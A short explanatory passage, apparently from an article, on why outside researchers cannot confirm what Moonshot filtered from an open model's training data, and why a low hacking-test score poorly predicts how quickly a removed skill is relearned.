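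Researchers don't need the developer's permission to study an open model's internal workings or repeat a safety test on exactly the same weights. But the weights don't come with a list of the training data, so researchers can't use them to confirm what Moonshot removed from the data.

A low score on a hacking test wouldn't be enough to establish how well the filtering works either. Marosi and Antal found that, among models that scored near the bottom on a withheld skill, the score was little better than chance at predicting which of two would relearn the skill with less data. The performance of a similar unfiltered model at the same level of general progress was a better predictor. Moonshot has such a model, the version that scored 90.5%, but it published only the filtered model's weights.
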